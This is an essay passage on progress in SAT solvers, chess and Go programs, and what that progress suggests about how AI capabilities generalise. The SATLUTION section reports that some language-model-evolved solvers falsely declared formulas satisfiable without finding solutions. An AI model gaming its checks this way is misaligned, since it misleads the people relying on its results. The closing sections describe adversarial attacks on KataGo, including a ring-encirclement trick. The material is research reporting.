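The formula could describe a meeting that Alice or Bob has to attend. Alice comes only if Carol does, and Bob and Carol refuse to be in the same room. Two of the eight possible guest lists work: Alice and Carol, or Bob alone. The formula is *satisfiable* because at least one list works. Adding two clauses, one requiring Bob and one requiring Carol, would make it *unsatisfiable*. Checking every combination is practical for three variables, but 300 variables have about 2 × 10⁹⁰ combinations.

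Stephen Cook proved in 1971 that SAT is *NP-complete*. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which a computer can quickly check a proposed solution, and Cook showed how to translate any of them into SAT. The translation produces a formula that describes the checking program, with a variable for each bit of the computer's memory at each moment and clauses that force each moment to follow from the one before. The formula is satisfiable exactly when some proposed solution would pass the check. A method that solved every formula quickly would therefore solve every problem in NP quickly, and most computer scientists believe that no such method exists.

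The same result makes a solver useful in fields its developers never considered. People translate questions about chip designs, software errors, plans and ciphers into SAT. Each new field needs its own translation, but the solver can stay as it is.

### From backtracking to clause learning

In the early 1990s the leading method was a form of backtracking search called *DPLL*, after its inventors Davis, Putnam, Logemann and Loveland. It guesses a value for one variable and works out what follows. If all but one of the items in a clause are false, the last one must be true. When every item in a clause is false, DPLL undoes its latest guess and tries the opposite value.

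Suppose a formula contains these four clauses, along with some easy ones about two other variables, q and r:

1. not p or x or y
2. not p or x or not y
3. not p or not x or y
4. not p or not x or not y

If p is true, no values of x and y satisfy all four clauses. DPLL might begin by guessing that p, q, r and x are all true. Clause 3 then forces y to be true, and clause 4 fails. DPLL changes x to false, clause 1 forces y to be true, and clause 2 fails. DPLL then returns to its latest guess with an untried value, which is r, changes it, and fails in the same two ways. After it changes q, it fails in those two ways again for each value of r. It has failed eight times before it changes p, which caused every failure. With 30 irrelevant variables instead of two, there could be more than two billion failures.

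João Marques-Silva and Karem Sakallah introduced *conflict-driven clause learning* (CDCL) in 1996 with their solver Grasp. A CDCL solver traces each failure to its cause. Clauses 3 and 4 differ only in whether they contain "y" or "not y", so "not p or not x" must be true whatever value y has. Logicians call this step *resolution*. The solver adds the new clause to the formula and jumps back to its guess about p, because q and r don't appear in the clause. Now p forces x to be false, clause 1 forces y to be true, and clause 2 fails. Resolving clauses 1 and 2 gives "not p or x", and resolving that with the first learned clause gives "not p". The solver has shown that p must be false after two failures, and it would need only two no matter how many irrelevant variables there were.

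A learned clause is a small special case that the solver derives as needed. It holds for one formula, and the solver normally discards it afterwards. The solver uses the same procedure to derive these clauses whether the formula describes a chip or a timetable.

### Additions to the core

Biere, Fleury and colleagues (2023), in *The SAT Museum*, list what each winning solver contributed. The main additions differ in how many kinds of formula they help:

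| Addition | What it does | Where it helps |
|---|---|---|
| Better guessing (Chaff, 2001) | Prefers variables involved in recent failures | Most formulas |
| Preprocessing (SatElite, 2005) | Simplifies the formula before the search, for example by eliminating variables | Most formulas |
| Rapid restarts (Rsat, 2007) | Drops the current guesses often, but keeps the learned clauses and remembers each variable's last value | Most formulas |
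| Simplification during search (PrecoSAT, 2009) | Repeats the simplification as the solver learns more | Most formulas |
| Local search (CaDiCaL, 2019) | Starts with a value for every variable and changes them one at a time to repair failed clauses | Mainly satisfiable formulas |
| Parity reasoning (CryptoMiniSat) | Treats statements that the number of true variables is odd or even as equations | Formulas with many such statements, as in cryptography |
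| Symmetry breaking (BreakID, satsuma) | Rules out some of the cases that are equivalent to others | Formulas with interchangeable parts |
| Bounded variable addition (SBVA-CaDiCaL, 2023) | Introduces a new variable as an abbreviation for a repeated pattern | Formulas with many repeated patterns, such as "at most one of these" |

Most of the additions up to 2019 work on formulas of any origin, so they fit the convergence hypothesis better than a list of separate tricks would. Parity reasoning is a clear special case, and its history shows that a solver's best-known feature may not explain its success. CryptoMiniSat, famous for parity reasoning, won the 2010 competition, but Biere and colleagues report that the winning version never used this feature because it could not recognise parity statements about more than two variables.

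Some solvers improved by becoming simpler, which suggests that progress did not consist only of adding special cases. MiniSat, released in 2003, left out features its developers considered redundant, and many later winners were built on its code. Kissat, the winner in 2020, had fewer ways of simplifying formulas than its predecessor CaDiCaL but used them more aggressively. Solvers that run on many processors at once had usually combined a variety of search strategies. In 2025 MallobSat's developers replaced most of that variety with nearly identical CDCL searches that share learned clauses. SAtRes, the research group behind MallobSat, reported in *MallobSat scores 1st in SAT Competition* (2025) that the solver won the parallel track by 3%.

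### How much solvers improved

Computers also became much faster during these years. To separate the two causes, Fichte, Hecher and Szeider (2020), in *A Time Leap Challenge for SAT-Solving*, ran three solvers from 1996 to 2003 and three from 2016 to 2019 on a computer from 1999 and on one from 2019. Each solver had 15 minutes for each of 200 formulas. The best result in each group was:

| | 1999 computer | 2019 computer |
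|---|---|---|
| Best old solver | 73 solved | 93 solved |
| Best new solver | 106 solved | 195 solved |

New software on the old computer solved 106 formulas, while old software on the new computer solved 93. Compared with the old software on the old computer, the new computer alone added 20 formulas and the new software alone added 33. Together they added 122, more than twice the sum of the separate gains. Newer techniques seem to make better use of extra speed and memory, so the progress can't be divided into fixed shares for hardware and software.

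*Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains*, Katja Grace's 2013 report for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, covered fields that included SAT, board games and the factoring of large numbers. She estimated that better algorithms had contributed 50% to 100% as much to progress in these fields as better hardware. She found that performance in recent SAT competitions had risen by 5% to 15% a year, depending on the type of problem, but the gains varied widely between individual problems. Measured progress was much faster in studies that chose their test problems after the fact than in the competitions.

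Fichte and colleagues also chose their problems after the fact, from a collection based on competitions in 2009 and 2012, and they left out formulas too large for the old computer to hold. Biere and colleagues call the experiment "bogus" because some of the old solvers gave wrong answers. Two of them, Grasp and zChaff, both reported a solution to a formula that has none. Such errors inflate the old solvers' scores, so correcting them would strengthen the case for better software.

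For the SAT Museum, Biere's team repaired old solvers so that they would run properly on modern machines. They tested 24 solvers on six sets of competition formulas, with the same hardware and a limit of 5,000 seconds per formula. They wanted to answer a claim that there had been no major breakthrough in performance for almost two decades. The best-known people making it were Sakallah and Marques-Silva, the inventors of CDCL. An extended version of the study, which Biere, Fleury and colleagues (2024), in *30 Years of Faster and Faster SAT Solving*, presented as a talk, gives exact counts and adds newer solvers and further formulas:

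| Solver | Solved of 324 from 2004 | Solved of 400 from 2022 | Solved of 400 from 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grasp (1997) | 5 | 7 | 15 |
| MiniSat (2006) | 167 | 147 | 125 |
| Glucose (2012) | 237 | 201 | 156 |
| Kissat-MAB (2021 winner) | 264 | 284 | 223 |
| Kissat-MAB-HyWalk (2022 winner) | 263 | 281 | 232 |
| SBVA-CaDiCaL (2023 winner) | 261 | 272 | 285 |

The 2021 winner solved nearly twice as many of the 2022 formulas as MiniSat did, which is strong evidence against the claim as stated. Progress came in jumps every three to five years. One followed the introduction of preprocessing, and another followed a group of changes between 2016 and 2020 that included local search. Still, all the solvers in the table use clause learning, so Sakallah and Marques-Silva would be right if they meant that nobody had replaced that central idea.

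#### Tuning to the competition

Biere and colleagues warn that developers test new techniques on the formulas of earlier competitions. The 2022 winner was a modified version of the 2021 winner. Its developers had access to the 2021 formulas, and it did better than its predecessor on those, as expected. But it solved three fewer of the 2022 formulas, which neither team could have used. To reduce this problem, the Museum includes formulas from as far back as 2002, which recent developers are unlikely to have tuned for. The curators disclose that they all take part in the competition or help organise it, and so have an interest in showing that it produces progress.

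The last column of the table shows how much a ranking can depend on the choice of formulas. SBVA-CaDiCaL beat the 2022 winner by 53 formulas on the 2023 set and lost to it by nine on the 2022 set. Its new technique, bounded variable addition, can replace the six clauses

(a or d), (a or e), (b or d), (b or e), (c or d), (c or e)

with five clauses that use a new variable x:

(not x or a), (not x or b), (not x or c), (x or d), (x or e)

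Both versions require that either a, b and c are all true, or d and e are both true. The abbreviation saves few clauses here, but it saves more as the pattern grows. With two groups of 20 variables, the pattern takes 400 clauses without the abbreviation and 40 with it.

Biere and colleagues suspect that several teams submitted formulas that suited their own techniques. The rules on the SAT Competition's *Benchmarks* page make this possible. Each team in the main track must contribute 20 new formulas, at least ten of which should take MiniSat more than a minute but be solvable by the team's own solver within an hour. A team with a new technique will naturally know of formulas on which it works. A new set of formulas is therefore not a random sample of what users need, even if no other developer has seen it.

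Tests on other uses of SAT solvers give mixed results. MaxSAT asks for values that satisfy as many clauses as possible, and programs for it often call a SAT solver repeatedly on slightly different formulas. The Museum paper cites a study by Stepan Kochemazov, Alexey Ignatiev and Marques-Silva that tested competition winners from 2016 to 2020 in this role. The winners did no better than MiniSat except on two families of problems. CaDiCaL beat MiniSat by a large margin in another task, which was to find the variables that have the same value in every solution. In a third study, which used solvers to reason about computer arithmetic, the newer solvers beat MiniSat, but the competition's second-best solver came seventh.

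### What clause learning cannot do

Some failures of clause learning have a mathematical cause that no tuning can remove. A person can see by counting that if 11 pigeons fly into 10 holes, at least two must share a hole. As a SAT formula, the problem has 110 variables, one for each pairing of a pigeon with a hole. Eleven clauses require every pigeon to have a hole, and 550 forbid any two pigeons from sharing one.

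The pigeonhole formula is unsatisfiable, and a CDCL solver has to prove this by resolution. In 1985 Armin Haken proved that the length of the shortest such proof grows exponentially with the number of holes. *Proofdoors and Efficiency of CDCL Solvers* (Singh, Vinyals and Ganesh, 2026) points out that a lower bound on the length of resolution proofs is also a lower bound on the solver's running time.

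Clauses are an inefficient way to express counts. Someone who places the pigeons one by one has to remember only how many holes are taken. Stating in clauses that at least ten of 20 holes are taken requires 167,960 clauses, one for each set of 11 holes, to say that the set includes a taken hole. Cook showed in 1976 that the proof becomes short if the prover may introduce new variables as abbreviations, as bounded variable addition does. Developers can also program a solver to count, or to recognise that the pigeons are interchangeable. All three methods go beyond plain resolution, which is necessary because Haken's limit applies however well a solver chooses guesses or deletes clauses.

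This is a precise example of the kind of ingredient that Benson-Tilsen suspects language models lack. Solvers improved on thousands of industrial formulas, but nobody could have inferred from those gains whether the same method would ever solve the pigeonhole formula for a few dozen pigeons.

Thomas Schaefer proved in 1978 that when a formula may use only certain types of constraint, the resulting problem is easy in six cases and NP-complete in all others. In one easy case, making every variable true always satisfies the formula, and in another, making every variable false does. In two more, each clause has at most one variable without a "not", or at most one with a "not". The last two are clauses with at most two variables, like the ones about the meeting, and parity equations, which a computer can solve by the elimination method taught in school algebra.

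Formulas with only two-variable clauses or only parity equations are easy to solve, but solving formulas that mix the two is NP-complete. A solver could therefore have a perfect method for each type and still have no fast method for the mixture, so mastering separate skills doesn't guarantee the ability to combine them.

A type of problem can also be easy in Schaefer's sense but hard for clause learning. Some sets of parity equations, known as Tseitin formulas, have only exponentially long resolution proofs, though Gaussian elimination solves them quickly. This is the reason to add parity reasoning to a solver as a separate method.

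### Why industrial formulas are often easy

Industrial formulas mix many types of clause, so they belong to a class that is NP-complete by Schaefer's theorem. Yet solvers routinely handle such formulas with millions of variables. Schaefer's classification depends only on which types of constraint a formula may use, not on how its parts connect, so researchers have looked to those connections to explain the solvers' success.

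One idea is *community structure*. In most industrial formulas the variables form clusters, with many clauses inside each cluster and few between clusters. A solver could then work on one cluster at a time. Several studies found that solvers tend to be faster on formulas with more pronounced clusters, but Singh and colleagues note strong counterexamples. Placing a hard pigeonhole formula beside a thousand small, unrelated, satisfiable formulas would produce one. The combined formula has very clear clusters, but its shortest refutation is as long as that of the pigeonhole formula alone.

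Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding CDCL Solvers via Scalability Studies and Proofdoors*, tested the idea on formulas from hardware design. To find out whether a circuit can enter a faulty state within *K* clock ticks, an engineer joins *K* copies of the circuit and uses a SAT solver to search for a route to the fault. The researchers took 766 such problems and varied *K* from 1 to 100, producing 76,600 formulas. They turned off CaDiCaL's simplification and its deletion of learned clauses, then measured how its running time grew with *K*. The growth was linear for 333 problems, faster than linear but not exponential for 268, exponential for 148, and without a clear pattern for 17.

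Even in one industrial field, about a fifth of the problems became exponentially harder with size. Community structure was equally strong in these problems and in those whose difficulty grew slowly, so it could not explain the difference. Two older measures of a formula's structure could not explain it either.

What did separate them was a new measure called a *proofdoor*, which Singh and colleagues had introduced. It describes a way to prove a formula unsatisfiable piece by piece. The prover cuts the formula into a row of chunks. After each chunk it writes down a summary that follows from the chunks so far, uses only variables that also occur later, and still contradicts the rest of the formula. Take this chain of 101 statements:

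x₁ is true; if x₁ then x₂; if x₂ then x₃; … ; if x₉₉ then x₁₀₀; x₁₀₀ is false

After the first statement the summary is "x₁ is true", after the second it is "x₂ is true", and so on. The prover needs to store only one clause at a time, and it reaches the contradiction in a single pass.

The main theorem is that short summaries lead to short proofs. Let *n* be the number of variables, *k* the number of chunks and *c* the largest number of clauses in a summary. Let *s* be the largest number of clauses from the previous summary that any one clause depends on, and let *w* measure how far a chunk's structure is from a simple chain. The formula then has a resolution proof whose length is at most proportional to

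*n* × 3^(*w*+*s*) × *k* × *c*

A proofdoor counts as small if *k* and *c* grow no faster than *n*, and *w* and *s* grow no faster than log *n*. For example, if *k* and *c* equal *n*, and *w* and *s* equal log₂ *n*, the limit is about n^6.2. Doubling the number of variables then multiplies the limit by about 72, whereas it would square an exponential limit such as 2ⁿ. Singh's team also showed that small proofdoors exist for formulas about whether adding two floating-point numbers in either order gives the same result.

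In experiments by Zhang and colleagues, CaDiCaL usually derived small summaries one after another on problems whose running time grew in proportion to *K*. On problems whose running time grew exponentially, the summaries the researchers sampled also grew exponentially, and the solver typically did not derive them in order. The solver's success also depended partly on how the formulas were written. When the researchers scrambled some of the easy ones, it chose its guesses in a worse order, the summaries became larger and it slowed down, even though the logical problem was the same.

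Proofdoors are still an incomplete explanation of why solvers succeed. The theorem about solvers assumes an idealised CDCL program that always makes the right guesses. Cutting the same arithmetic formula in a bad place can make the summaries exponentially large, and deciding whether a given way of cutting works is NP-hard. Proofdoors are therefore more useful for explaining why a solver succeeded than for predicting whether it will succeed on a new formula.

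If the explanation is right, clause learning works on industrial problems it wasn't designed for because many of them can be solved in small, mostly local steps. It works on a wide range of problems, but not on the pigeonhole formula.

### Language models as solver developers

Until recently, people found and programmed almost all the improvements to solvers. In *Autonomous Code Evolution Meets NP-Completeness*, Yu, Liang and colleagues (2025) gave much of that work to SATLUTION, a system in which language models plan changes to a solver and write the code. It started with five solvers from the 2024 competition. In each cycle it changed a solver's code, checked that the answers were still correct, and measured its speed on the 400 formulas from 2024. After 70 cycles, the researchers tested the resulting solvers on the 2025 formulas. The best one solved 347, while the winner of the 2025 competition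 solved 334 on the same machines.

Two other SATLUTION solvers solved 345 and 344 formulas, so the result doesn't depend on one lucky program. It shows transfer from one year's formulas to the next, but the two sets differed only moderately. *The Results of SAT Competition 2025* (Codel, Fazekas and colleagues, 2025) lists only 184 of the 400 formulas as new submissions. Another 116 were unused submissions from earlier years, and 100 came from a collection of past competition formulas.

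Yu and colleagues' description of the solvers they beat as human-designed is only partly true. Ding, Luo and colleagues (2025) explain in *A Self-Optimizing Framework for SAT Solvers via Population Evolution* that the 2025 winner, AE-Kissat-MAB, was a version of Kissat that its developers had improved with three language models. It won because of its results on satisfiable formulas and did not reach the top three on unsatisfiable ones. The runner-up was Kissat, and Biere, Faller and colleagues (2025) write in *CaDiCaL, Gimsatul, IsaSAT and Kissat Entering the SAT Competition 2025* that they had entered essentially the same version as in 2024. The comparison with human developers was therefore partly with their work from the year before.

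SATLUTION's early progress came partly from combining the strengths of the five original solvers. Later changes included letting a solver adjust its own settings during a search, more compact storage, and the existing symmetry-breaking tool BreakID. These changes refine or combine known ideas, and none replaces clause learning. The researchers could not isolate what each change contributed because the system had added more than 10,000 lines of closely connected code.

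The changes also depended on how the researchers measured success. While the main measure was the number of formulas solved, the solvers improved mostly on unsatisfiable ones. When the researchers added a score for speed, the improvement shifted to satisfiable formulas. In trials without human-written rules, some versions declared a formula satisfiable without finding a solution. The rules forbade this and any code written for one particular formula.

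Demski's argument about endless retries fits SATLUTION well. Of the solvers it produced, 11 crashed on some formulas, four failed correctness tests and nine became much slower. The system automatically detected and discarded these versions. The project cost less than $20,000. But people had written the checking program in advance, and the models often struggled when working entirely on their own. Yu and colleagues found that the models planned programming tasks well but lacked ideas about SAT, so people chose the general direction in the later stages.

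AutoSAT, a related system by Yiwen Sun and colleagues, had narrower success. It used language models to rewrite the rules that guide a solver's choices during a search. It beat MiniSat on 12 of 19 collections of formulas but beat Kissat on only four.

### The return of symmetry

In 2026 Kissat won the main track in combination with satsuma, a symmetry-breaking tool. Together they solved 276 formulas, according to SAtRes' *Our FLoC 2026* (2026). AE-Kissat-MAB officially solved 327 the year before, but the formulas were different, so the lower score doesn't mean solvers got worse.

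Symmetry slows a solver because ruling out one case doesn't rule out its equivalents. With 11 pigeons and 10 holes, there are about 1.4 × 10¹⁴ ways to relabel the pigeons and holes without changing the problem. *Orbitopal Fixing in SAT* (Anders, Codel and Heule, 2026) notes that even modern solvers keep searching regions equivalent to ones they have already explored. Before the search starts, the tool Satsuma (Anders, Brenner and Rattan, 2026) checks the formula for particular kinds of symmetry, such as a table whose rows are interchangeable, and adds clauses that exclude redundant cases.

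The name of the winning entry, satsuma-iter+kissat, suggests that it used a newer method that repeats this process. The method, described in *Simplify, Order, Break, Repeat* (Anders, Codel and Heule, 2026), adds only clauses with one or two variables, which make it possible to simplify the formula a great deal. The simpler formula may have further symmetries, so the tool can repeat the process. The pigeonhole formula shows why repetition could help. Since the pigeons and holes are interchangeable, a solver may assume that the last pigeon sits in the last hole. That leaves ten pigeons and nine holes, and the same step works again until two pigeons remain for one hole. The method improved CaDiCaL's score for speed by 22% on the formulas of the 2025 competition and by 12% on the larger collection of past competition formulas.

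Extra computing power helped less in 2026 than one might expect. A parallel solver that also used satsuma solved 300 formulas with 32 processor cores and 1,000 seconds per formula. With 800 cores and 200 seconds per formula, it solved 301. The 800-core setup allowed 32 times as much total processor time as the main track, and the solver solved 25 more formulas than the main track's winner.

### General procedures and special structures

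The best evidence for convergence in this history is the performance of old solvers on formulas written long after them. MiniSat's 2006 version solved 147 of the 400 formulas from the 2022 competition. At least three quarters of a recent competition's formulas are new, so at most 100 of the 400 were old, and at least 47 of the 147 were formulas its developers could not have prepared for. Most of the later gains up to 2022 also came from techniques that apply to formulas from any field.

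The accumulation hypothesis fits the winners of 2023 and 2026 better. Both added a way to exploit a structure that clause learning handles badly, and the benefit depended on how many test formulas had that structure. But these special cases are broad. Satsuma's developers designed it for certain kinds of symmetry, which can occur in a timetable as well as in a puzzle about pigeons, so one addition can cover problems from many fields.

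Researchers, and recently language models, made all of this progress. A solver keeps nothing it learns from one formula to the next, and someone else has to translate each new problem into clauses. A forecaster who understood clause learning in 2001 could reasonably have expected it to spread to new industries. But they would have needed Haken's theorem, not competition scores, to know that it could never efficiently prove the pigeonhole principle, a basic counting argument.

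## Chess and Go programs

Forecasters of computer chess had no theorem to rely on, and eminent ones both underestimated and overestimated how hard the problem was. Herbert Simon, a founder of AI research, predicted in 1957 that a program would be world champion within ten years, but in the mid-1970s the best programs still played like good amateurs. In his 1979 book *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter speculated that a program able to beat anyone at chess would have to be generally intelligent. He suggested that such a program might decline a game because it was bored with chess and would rather talk about poetry.

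IBM's Deep Blue, which could only play chess, lost a match to the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1996 and won the rematch in 1997 by 3½ to 2½. Hofstadter later admitted he had been "dead wrong". The case fits Benson-Tilsen's missing update unusually well. Anyone could see from Deep Blue's design that it was not general, so the probability *g* in the earlier formula was zero, and its victory could only mean that winning at chess does not require generality.

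### How Deep Blue played

A chess program looks ahead by building a *game tree*, which contains its possible moves, the opponent's replies, its answers to those replies, and so on. It scores the positions at the ends of the tree and works backwards, assuming that each side picks its best move. A player has about 35 legal moves in a typical position, so a tree with four moves for each side ends in about 35⁸ positions, or two trillion.

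*Alpha-beta pruning*, a technique from the early decades of AI, lets a program skip most of the two trillion positions. Suppose the program has found that a rook move leads to an even position. It then considers a knight move and finds that the opponent can reply by winning the program's queen. It can reject the knight move without examining any other reply, because this one already makes the move worse than the rook move. If the program always happens to examine the best moves first, it has to score only about three million positions. Deep Blue scored up to 200 million positions a second, so at best pruning would have cut its search from three hours to a small fraction of a second.

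The same pruning works in checkers and many other games, but most of Deep Blue's other parts were specific to chess. Its engineers, advised by grandmasters, built about 8,000 features into its chips for scoring positions, such as the safety of the king. The 1996 version had about 6,400, and they added some of the others to correct weaknesses that appeared in the first match. Grandmasters also prepared an opening book of about 4,000 positions, and the program could consult statistics from 700,000 grandmaster games. Its endgame tables gave the correct result of every position with five or fewer pieces, but it needed the search to connect these stored results to the rest of the game.

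In *Retrospective Review of Godel, Escher, Bach*, written after Kasparov beat Deep Blue in their first match, the computer scientist Ernest Davis described how narrow the program was. He wrote that it could not determine whether a bishop on a black square would ever reach a white one. Davis thought Kasparov had won by stepping back from the game, finding the program's weaknesses and exploiting them. He expected a future program to overcome this advantage, as one did a year later, but he still believed that a reasoner who can abstract is far more adaptable than one who cannot.

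### Why Go was harder

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a board with 361 points, and each tries to surround more territory than the other. A player captures a connected group of enemy stones by filling all of its *liberties*, the empty points next to it.

Scoring positions was an even greater obstacle for Go programs than the number of possible moves, which is far larger than in chess. In chess, adding up the values of the pieces gives a useful first estimate. The value of a Go stone depends on whether its group will survive, which can depend on stones on the other side of the board. Programmers spent decades writing patterns and rules for such judgments, and a rule that corrected one mistake could cause another. In 1998 the researcher Martin Müller, a strong amateur, gave one of the best programs a handicap of 29 stones, in effect 29 free moves, and still won.

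*Monte Carlo tree search*, which Rémi Coulom introduced in 2006, avoids the need to score unfinished positions. The program repeats four steps thousands of times:

1. It follows the moves that look most promising so far until it reaches a position it has not tried.
2. It adds that position to the tree.
3. It finishes the game with random or nearly random moves.
4. It records the win or loss for every move along the path.

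It then plays the move it has tried most often. A common rule for the first step picks the move with the highest value of

wins/*n* + *c* × √(ln *N*/*n*)

where *n* is the number of times the program has tried the move, *N* is the number of times it has reached the position, and *c* controls how much it explores. Suppose *c* = 1 and *N* = 100. A move with 36 wins in 60 tries scores 0.88, while one with 5 wins in 10 tries scores 1.18. The program tries the second move next, even though its record is worse, because it knows less about it.

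In its basic form, this method needs only the rules of the game. By 2013, Coulom's program Crazy Stone could beat a professional, Yoshio Ishida, with a four-stone handicap. The strongest programs still used Go patterns to make the simulated games more realistic, so the new search had reduced the need for special knowledge without removing it.

### From AlphaGo to AlphaZero

DeepMind's AlphaGo added two kinds of neural network. A *policy network* suggested moves. It learned first from about 30 million positions in games between strong human players and then from games against versions of itself. A *value network* estimated who would win. The search tried the suggested moves first and judged each new position by combining the value network's estimate with the result of a simulated game. In 2016 AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in history, by four games to one. In the game Lee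 won, AlphaGo played badly after he made an unexpected move.

In 2017 AlphaGo Zero did without the human games, the hand-written features and the simulated endings. It began with a random network and played against itself. At each turn the tree search looked ahead and so usually chose better moves than the network alone would have. Training then adjusted the network to reduce the error

(*z* − *v*)² − Σ π log *p*

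Here *z* is the result of the game (1 for a win and −1 for a loss), and *v* is the network's prediction of it. For each move, π is the share of the search devoted to that move, and *p* is the probability the network gave it. The first term improves the network's evaluation of positions, and the second trains it to propose, without searching, the moves that the search found. A better network improves the next search, so the cycle can continue without human examples.

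AlphaZero applied the same procedure to chess and shogi, a Japanese relative of chess, as well as to Go:

| Program | Main knowledge supplied besides the rules | Results |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo | Human games, Go features and patterns | Beat Lee Sedol 4–1 |
| AlphaGo Zero | The symmetries of the Go board | Beat the version that played Lee 100–0 |
| AlphaZero | A way to encode each game's board and moves | Chess: 155 wins, 6 losses and 839 draws against Stockfish. Shogi: won 91% of games against Elmo. Go: won 61% against AlphaGo Zero |

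A later program, MuZero, did not even need the rules for its search, because it learned to predict the consequences of its moves.

Each step removed some human knowledge, which supports the view that one procedure can replace many special cases. But AlphaZero was general only as a method. DeepMind trained a separate network for each game, and the chess network could not play Go. When DeepMind's researchers and the former world champion Vladimir Kramnik studied nine variants of chess in 2020, including one without castling, they trained AlphaZero again for each variant.

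The method also depended on conditions that few kinds of work offer. A computer can play a game of chess in seconds and determine the winner exactly, so AlphaZero could learn chess from about 44 million games. Ngo pointed out that a chief executive cannot get that much practice. Where those conditions held, adding a new game took days of computing instead of years of programming.

### Stockfish and Leela

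The hand-built approach continued after AlphaZero's victory. Volunteers have developed Stockfish, a free chess program, since 2008 through thousands of small changes. Since 2013 they have tested proposed changes on Fishtest, a network of donated computers where the old and new versions play each other.

Most successful changes are too small to notice by watching games. Chess players measure strength in Elo points, and a player who is *d* points stronger than an opponent has an expected score of 1/(1 + 10^(−*d*/400)), counting a draw as half a win. An advantage of two points raises the expected score from 50% to 50.29%. If half of all games are draws, it takes about 60,000 games for this gain to reach twice the standard error.

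Fishtest therefore uses a *sequential probability ratio test*. It compares how probable the results are under two assumptions, for example that the change adds nothing and that it adds two points. It accepts the change when the results are 19 times as probable under the second assumption and rejects it when they are 19 times as probable under the first. Until either happens, it plays more games. A worthless change passes about 5% of the time. Developers usually require a change to pass in both fast and slower games, which reduces a worthless change's chance of passing to about one in 400.

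This accumulation is disciplined because the test favors changes that help on average across a wide range of openings, so a fix for one famous position would rarely pass. Like the later additions to SAT solvers, each trick is specialized but has to be fairly broad to be kept.

In August 2020 Stockfish's developers added a small neural network for scoring positions, using a design Yu Nasu had invented for shogi programs two years earlier. A move changes only a few of the network's inputs, so Stockfish can update most of the calculation with a few additions and subtractions and still examine millions of positions a second on an ordinary processor. The new version gained about 100 Elo points, as much as 50 successful changes worth two points each. In 2023 the developers deleted the hand-written scoring rules, a large collection of special cases, and left all scoring to the network. The search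 was still hand-tuned.

Stockfish's main rival, Leela Chess Zero, began in 2018 as a public project to reproduce AlphaZero's method. It examines far fewer positions but uses a larger network, which seems to do some looking ahead even without a search. Leela beat Stockfish in two finals of the Top Chess Engine Championship (TCEC), one in 2019 and one in 2020. Stockfish then won every season from the 18th, later in 2020, to the 27th in 2025. In a separate knockout event, the TCEC Cup, Leela won in 2023 with a network based on the transformer, the architecture behind language models, as Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) note in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*

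Stockfish's success reflects both accumulated hand-built improvements and learning. Its run of championships began shortly before it adopted a neural network, so the hand-built program was already competitive with Leela. But its later networks learned from data published by the Leela project, which the Stockfish developers called "essential" when they announced version 17 in 2024. Stockfish, now the strongest chess program, combines a learned evaluation of positions with thousands of tested adjustments to its search, and it still plays only chess.

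### The attack on encircled groups

Go has about 10¹⁷² possible positions, so a strong program has to play well in positions that are new to it. Such a program is good evidence for the convergence hypothesis within Go. Attacks on KataGo, the strongest freely available Go program, showed a limit to what it had learned.

Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained an opponent specifically to beat KataGo in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022). The attacker started with a random network and played against fixed versions of KataGo, moving on to stronger ones as it improved. It could use KataGo's network to predict replies when choosing its moves.

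The first attacker learned to trick KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead. The trick worked only when KataGo did little or no search. The researchers blocked it with a hand-written rule about when KataGo could pass, and the attacker then lost all 1,000 test games.

The researchers trained a second attacker against the protected program, using about 14% of the computing power that had gone into KataGo. This attacker found a different trick. It lets KataGo surround a group of the attacker's stones, so that KataGo's stones form a large ring, then gradually encircles the ring from outside and captures it. KataGo typically predicted that it would win with more than 99% confidence until shortly before the capture, often until just one move before.

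The second attacker also beat KataGo without the passing rule. More searching helped KataGo, but not enough:

| KataGo's search, in visits to positions per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| 4,096 | 97% |
| 1 million | 82% |
| 10 million | 72% |

The researchers estimate that KataGo with 4,096 visits is already much stronger than the best human players. With ten million visits, it would take more than an hour per move on a good home computer. The attacker that beat KataGo loses to human amateurs, so it did not win by playing Go well.

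Kellin Pelrine, a member of the team and a strong amateur player, studied the attacker's games and learned to use the trick without a computer's help. He beat a top-ranked KataGo program on a public server in more than 90% of games, and won even after giving it a nine-stone handicap. Other players used the trick against several other Go programs. Davis's remark about finding an opponent's weakness applies here, except that a computer found the weakness and a person understood it well enough to use it elsewhere.

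A match in July 2026 shows how unusual Pelrine's result was. An amateur who knew the ring trick could beat KataGo even after giving it a head start, but Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, needed a head start to beat it by ordinary play. Shin won two games to one with a two-stone handicap, and KataGo had only 20 seconds per move. He began the deciding game with a lead of 18.5 points and an estimated 99% chance of winning, according to Now Finance's *AI大戰丨圍棋世一逆轉擊敗AI KataGo 奪逾百萬獎金* (2026). He protected the lead by avoiding fights and concentrating on territory, according to Seoul Shinmun's *AI 바둑神 꺾은 ‘인간승리’…신진서, 카타고 상대 극적인 역전승* (2026).

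### What KataGo had learned about groups

KataGo's developer, David Wu, suggested how such a program could judge most groups correctly but fail on rings. KataGo's network at the time was *convolutional*, which means each layer passes information mainly between neighbouring points. It could count a group's liberties by passing running totals from stone to stone and adding new liberties along the way. That works when the group is shaped like a line or a branching tree. In a ring, the total can come back to where it started, and the network may count the same liberties two or three times, which makes the group appear much safer than it is.

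Wu found that KataGo's misjudgments usually disappeared when he broke the ring and kept the other important features of the position. He estimated that large, vulnerable rings occur in fewer than one in 1,000 games. KataGo trained on many millions of games, so some must have contained these rings, but a method of counting that also worked on rings would have reduced its average error very little. The quantisation model predicts that a network will learn such a rarely useful skill late, if at all.

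On this account, KataGo's mistake is like that of a person who has learned a rule without one of its conditions. The program could evaluate groups it had never seen, so it had learned more than a list of remembered groups. But its concept of a safe group matched the human concept only on the shapes that mattered in its training.

#### Attempts to repair it

From the end of 2022, Wu started 0.08% of KataGo's training games from positions with rings. The original attacker soon won almost no games. Wang and colleagues then trained it further, and its win rate recovered to 47% against KataGo with 4,096 visits.

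Tseng and colleagues tested three defences in 2024. They examined later versions of KataGo that had trained on more ring positions. They also took an older version through nine rounds in which an attacker learned to beat it and it learned to beat the attacker. Finally, in case the convolutional design was to blame, they trained a transformer network, which can connect distant points directly. Each defended program lost many games to a newly trained attacker, even with 65,536 visits per move:

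| Defence | Form of the new attack | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
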